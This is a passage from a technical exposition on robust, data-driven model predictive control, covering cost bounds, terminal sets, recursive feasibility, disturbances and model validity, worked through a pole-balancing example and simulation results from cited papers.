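Requiring $V$ to be quadratic can by itself loosen the bound. Consider a linear system whose state is first the number 1, then the pair $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, then one of that pair's two entries, and then zero. The model determines the sign and the entry. With squared stage costs, the total is always $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. But $V$ must be at least 2 at the pair $(1,0)$, because the entry 1 costs 1 now and may cost 1 again at the next step. The same holds at $(0,1)$. For any quadratic function, the average of the values at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ equals the sum of the values at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which here is at least 4. So $V$ is at least 4 at either $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, although the true remaining cost is 3 at both, and the bound at the start is at least 5 instead of 4.

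A single linear feedback is most wasteful when the actuators have limits. Suppose the pole's motor can't push harder than 1 and the tilt starts at 4. A gain that respects the limit at tilt 4 can be at most 0.25, so the tilt may shrink by only 5% per step, and the certified cost is $16/(1-0.95^2)$, or 164. The controller needs such a weak gain only while the tilt is large. If it solves the program again at every step, the allowed gain rises as the tilt falls, so it pushes at full strength until the pole is nearly upright, and the worst-case cost is only 75. The bound at the start is still 164, because the program calculates it for a gain that never changes.

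Xie and colleagues also recompute the gain at each step. They tested the method on a simulated active suspension with four state components, 150 recorded transitions and limits on the input and the state:

| Controller | Cost over 150 steps | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| One gain, computed at the start | 766.8 | none |
| Gain recomputed at every step | 684.9 | 0.26 s |
| Gain recomputed, uncertainty set updated during the run | 480.8 | 0.40 s |

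On one simulated system, recomputing the gain lowered the incurred cost by 11%, and updating the set lowered it by a further 30%. Judging how loose the bound is would require comparing $\gamma$ with the cost under the worst model in the set.

### Nonlinear dynamics

Wei and colleagues extend the program to systems that are linear in a known dictionary of functions. Their feedback is linear in these functions, so it is nonlinear in the state, while $V$ stays quadratic in the state. The nonlinear functions must satisfy a known quadratic inequality, such as $\sin^2 x \le x^2$ for a sine. The program gives this inequality a weight, as it does for the recorded transitions.

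The paper's stability proof wrongly claims that the matrix in the quadratic inequality has a definite sign. This doesn't follow from the inequality and is false for the values in the paper's example. The error is harmless because the proof requires the sign only for states paired with their own dictionary values, and the inequality guarantees that sign for those pairs.

In simulations of a robot arm with a flexible joint, the method used 25 recorded transitions. With disturbances of up to 0.01 in each state component, its average cost over 50 runs was 3.50, compared with 5.62 for a controller with one fixed gain and 3.71 for one that fitted a single model by least squares and then planned robustly. Solving the program took 0.13 to 0.15 seconds per step, longer than the robot's sampling period of 0.1 seconds, so this implementation was too slow for real-time use.

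With 10 records, the program had no solution. As Wei and colleagues added data, the incurred cost fell, then rose for the largest datasets. They attribute the rise to diverging trajectories in the data, which make the uncertainty set less accurate. But in exact arithmetic extra data can't raise the bound $\gamma$, because the solver can give the new records zero weight. The rise more likely comes from numerical error and from the program minimising the bound rather than the incurred cost.

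A wrong dictionary did more damage. With a cosine in place of the sine, some state components never settled at zero. The cosine equals 1 at the origin, so it violates the quadratic inequality exactly where the controller is supposed to bring the system to rest. The designer's choice of scale also matters. Tripling the sine degraded performance significantly, although the dictionary could still express exactly the same dynamics.

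Sometimes the designer can't list the nonlinear functions but can bound their size. Xie, Berberich and Allgöwer (2026), in *Data-Driven Min-Max MPC with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, consider an unknown term $\Delta(z)$ that depends on a known combination $z$ of state and input. They assume that a quadratic expression in $z$ and $\Delta(z)$ has a non-negative sum over every run. In their building-heating example, the unknown effect of the temperature deviation lies between two known multiples of that deviation.

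In this case no change of variables makes the conditions linear in all the unknowns at once. Xie and colleagues therefore alternate between two semidefinite programs, each of which keeps some variables fixed. The alternation may stop before it reaches the lowest possible $\gamma$, but any solution that satisfies the conditions gives a valid bound. In a two-state simulation with 20 recorded transitions, recomputing the feedback at each step lowered the cost by 10.8% compared with keeping the initial feedback.

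### From a finite plan to an endless guarantee

An MPC controller that plans $H$ steps ahead has a cost bound only for those steps. To extend the bound past step $H$, the designer supplies a terminal set $X_f$, a terminal rule that takes over inside it, and a terminal cost $V_f$. From any state in $X_f$, and under every model, the rule must respect all limits, keep the next state in $X_f$, and reduce $V_f$ by at least the stage cost. The planner then minimises the worst-case cost of $H$ steps plus $V_f$ at the last state, which must lie in $X_f$.

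Let $J(x)$ be the lowest value that the planner can achieve from state $x$. After one step, it can keep the rest of the old plan and append one step of the terminal rule. The longer plan ends in $X_f$ again, so the planning problem still has a solution, a property called recursive feasibility. The appended step doesn't raise the planned cost either, because $V_f$ falls by at least the cost of that step. Hence

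$$J(x_{t+1}) \le J(x_t) - c(x_t,u_t),$$

so $J$ is a Lyapunov function and $J(x_0)$ bounds the total cost of replanning forever. The plan has to consist of feedback rules for this to work under uncertainty, because the appended action depends on where the state ends up, and that differs between models.

For the pole whose motor can't push harder than 1, the rule $u = -0.6x$ respects the limit up to a tilt of 1.67, so $X_f$ can be the interval from $-1.67$ to 1.67, with $V_f = 1.5625x^2$. Suppose the designer keeps this terminal cost but drops the terminal set. From a tilt of 6, full thrust leaves a tilt of at most 6.2 after one step, so a planner that looks one step ahead computes a total cost of $36 + 1.5625 \cdot 6.2^2$, or about 96. But if $a = 1.2$, the tilt keeps growing even at full thrust, and the actual cost is infinite. The computed cost is wrong because $V_f$ is based on the rule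 $u = -0.6x$, which at a tilt of 6.2 requires a push of 3.7, more than the motor can deliver.

With the terminal set, the planner would find no valid plan from a tilt of 6 and report failure at once. It can start from tilts up to 2.2 with one step of lookahead, 3.7 with five steps and 4.5 with ten. No horizon is long enough for tilts of 5 or more, because full thrust can't reduce them if $a = 1.2$.

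Recursive feasibility matters most when the state is limited as well as the push. Suppose the tilt must stay below 8, and the planner checks only the next tilt against this limit. Starting from 6 with $a = 1.2$, it finds an allowed push at each of the first six steps. The tilt is then 7.99, and no push the motor can deliver will keep the next tilt below 8.

To see what the terminal cost contributes, suppose there are no limits but pushing is heavily penalised, with stage cost $x^2 + 10u^2$, and the planner knows that $a = 1.2$. With two steps of lookahead and no terminal cost, it pushes so weakly that the tilt grows by 9% at every step. It predicts a cost of 2.3 from tilt 1, but the actual total is infinite. A horizon of three steps is enough to stabilise the pole, with a total cost of 30.4, and a fourth step reduces the total to 8.8. The best policy achieves 6.9. A long enough horizon can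 replace the terminal cost, but the designer then needs another argument to show that the horizon is long enough.

For linear systems whose dynamics drift over time, Xie and colleagues compute the terminal ingredients before the run, using only prior knowledge to find a backup gain and a quadratic function that work for every value the dynamics can take. At each later step, the planner uses recent data to minimise the worst-case cost of one step plus the backup function at the next state. They plan only one step ahead because they would have to allow for the drift at each additional step. The backup gain is always a valid choice, so the program remains solvable and the bound from the first step holds for the whole run.

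In simulations without noise, the incurred cost was 17.6% to 18.6% lower than with the backup gain alone. With noise, the reduction was 11.5% in one example and 23.4% in the other.

They also tried a case in which prior knowledge was not enough. The system had two components. At each step, one was multiplied by an unknown factor between 0.9 and 1.3 and the other by an unknown factor between 0.2 and 0.6, and one input acted on both. The first program had no solution, so they applied random inputs for ten steps and then solved the program with the resulting data. The method worked from then on, but there was no guarantee for those ten steps.

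The ranges themselves allow a safe controller. The input has a coefficient of 0.3 in the first component, so a feedback of $-1.5x_1$ shrinks that component to between 45% and 85% of its value at each step, and the second component shrinks on its own. The program fails because the method encloses the ranges in an ellipsoid, which also contains models where the input has a different effect.

### Planning with the nominal model alone

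Many MPC controllers plan with the nominal model as if it were exact and rely on replanning to correct the errors. They can still have an infinite-horizon bound. Let $V_H(x)$ be the lowest cost of $H$ steps under the nominal model, without a terminal cost. Let $\hat x^+$ be the next state that the model predicts and $x^+$ the real one. Since $V_H(x) = c(x,u) + V_{H-1}(\hat x^+)$,

$$V_H(x^+) = V_H(x) - c(x,u) + \left[V_H(\hat x^+) - V_{H-1}(\hat x^+)\right] + \left[V_H(x^+) - V_H(\hat x^+)\right].$$

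The first bracket is the extra cost of planning one step further, and it usually shrinks as the horizon grows. The second is the effect of the model error. Suppose that, for all states and all models in the set, the first bracket is at most $\eta_H$ times the stage cost and the second at most $\delta$ times. If $\eta_H + \delta < 1$, then $V_H$ still falls by a fixed share of the stage cost at every step, and

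$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c(x_t,u_t) \le \frac{V_H(x_0)}{1-\eta_H-\delta}.$$

Consider again the pole with stage cost $x^2 + 10u^2$ and no limits. The planner uses $a = 1.1$, while the true value may be as high as 1.2:

| Steps ahead $H$ | Horizon term $\eta_H$ | Model term $\delta$ | Bound on total cost | Bound is finite for $a$ below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | none | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.44 | none | 1.19 |
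| 4 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 14.3 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 9.6 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 7.7 | 1.37 |

With three steps of lookahead, the controller would stabilise the nominal system at a total cost of 7.9, but under $a = 1.2$ the tilt grows. A longer horizon tolerates more model error. Extending it beyond ten steps helps little, because the bound falls only from 7.7 to 7.6 as $H$ goes to infinity, while a planner given $a = 1.2$ would incur a cost of 6.9. Better data help more at that point, since lowering the upper limit on $a$ to 1.15 reduces the ten-step bound to 6.1.

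The bound is exact here because every term is a multiple of $x^2$. In a nonlinear system, the designer must find values of $\eta_H$ and $\delta$ that work at all relevant states, which makes the bound looser. The model error must also go to zero as the system comes to rest. If it doesn't, the second bracket is positive at states where the stage cost is almost zero, and no finite $\delta$ is large enough.

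### Disturbances that never stop

A gust of up to 0.1 at every step is an error of this kind. With $u = -0.6x$, the next tilt is at most $0.6|x| + 0.1$, so in the limit the tilt stays within 0.25 of upright. If $a = 1.2$ and the gusts always push the same way at full strength, the tilt approaches 0.25 and the cost per step approaches 0.0625. The total cost is then infinite, even though the controller still keeps the tilt bounded.

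The planner can bound the average cost by allowing $V$ to rise a little. If

$$V(x^+) \le V(x) - c(x,u) + d$$

for every model and every disturbance, then adding up gives a cost of at most $V(x_0) + dH$ over $H$ steps, so the average is at most $d$ in the limit. For the pole, $V = 2.5x^2$ and $d = 0.0625$ satisfy the condition, because

$$2.5x^2 - x^2 + 0.0625 - 2.5\,(0.6|x| + 0.1)^2 = 0.6\,(|x| - 0.25)^2 \ge 0.$$

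The cost over $H$ steps is therefore at most $2.5 + 0.0625H$, and no upper bound below 0.0625 on the long-run average cost per step is valid. If the gusts are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the expected average cost is at most 0.0156, a quarter of the worst-case bound.

Xie and colleagues build the same allowance into their semidefinite program for constant linear systems. If the noise never exceeds $\epsilon$, they use $d = q\epsilon^2$, where the designer chooses the constant $q$. For the pole, the smallest possible $q$ is 6.25, which reproduces $d = 0.0625$. In the suspension example, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $q = 500{,}000$, so noise adds at most 0.005 per step to the bound, or 0.75 over the 150 steps.

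They also prove that the state approaches the region where $V \le q^2\epsilon^2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$, and then stays there. This result is looser, and for the pole it allows tilts up to 0.40 instead of 0.25. For the suspension, it guarantees only that the excess of $V$ over this level shrinks by 0.02% per step, although the simulated system reached the region after seven steps. The value of $q$ must be chosen carefully, because at $q = 100$ the program had no solution, and at ten million the region already contained the starting state, so the controller never updated its gain.

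On a one-dimensional system, Xie and colleagues' method still had a solution with noise of up to 0.068. An earlier data-driven method, which keeps a safety margin from each constraint, failed at 0.00012. The comparison puts the earlier method at a disadvantage because it is designed for measurement errors. To apply it, they converted the disturbance into a measurement error that grows with each predicted step, reaching about 57 times its original size after 20 steps.

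All these bounds depend on a correct limit on the disturbance. When Wei and colleagues gave their program a limit about a quarter of the real size, the robot arm oscillated visibly. With the correct limit, the robust version still stabilised the arm at disturbances ten times larger than in the main test, while the version that ignored disturbances during the run diverged. For even larger disturbances, the robust program had no solution.

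### Noise without a limit

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so from any state in a bounded region, a large enough shock can push the system out in one step. The probability of such a shock is at least some fixed $\rho > 0$ at every state in the region, so the probability of staying inside for $n$ steps is at most $(1-\rho)^n$, which goes to zero. With probability 1, the system eventually leaves the region, regardless of the region's size or the controller.

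How long this takes varies enormously. Suppose the gusts on the pole are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05, and $a = 1.2$. With $u = -0.6x$, the tilt has a long-run standard deviation of 0.0625, so it is more than 0.25 from upright in about one step in 16,000 and more than 0.5 from upright in about one step in $10^{15}$. A run of a million steps that starts upright therefore stays within the 0.5 limit with a probability of more than 0.99999999.

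The expected average cost also stays finite, at no more than $1.5625 \cdot 0.05^2$, or about 0.004. This bound requires the linear model to hold at every tilt, including the huge ones that the noise will eventually produce.

### A model that holds only near the data

Learned models are usually accurate only in the region that the data cover. Suppose the pole's linear model leaves out an effect of up to $0.2x^2$. With $u = -0.6x$, the size of the next tilt is then at most $0.6|x| + 0.2x^2$, which is smaller than $|x|$ only when $|x|$ is below 2. A pole that starts at a tilt of 1.9 therefore comes upright, but one that starts at 2.1 may fall further at every step. If the tilt starts between $-1$ and 1, each step shrinks it to at most 80% of its size, so it stays in that interval and $V = x^2/(1-0.64)$, or $2.78x^2$, bounds the total cost. Without proof that the tilt stays there, the inequality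 for $V$ might fail after the first step.

With several state components, the state can leave the region even if $V$ falls everywhere in it. For example, a system that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10% always brings it closer to the origin, but it moves the corner $(1,1)$ of a square region to $(0, 1.27)$, which is outside. The designer has to choose a set of the form $V(x) \le v$ that fits inside the region, here a disc of radius 1. Since $V$ never rises, a state that starts in such a set can't leave it.

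Persistent disturbances set a minimum size for the region. With gusts of up to 0.1, the pole can reach any tilt below 0.25 even if it starts upright. If the data confirm the model only up to a tilt of 0.2, four gusts in the same direction can carry the pole past that limit. If the noise is Gaussian, no bounded region is large enough. The designer must then either learn something about the dynamics outside the region or accept a guarantee that covers a fixed number of steps and has a small probability of failure.
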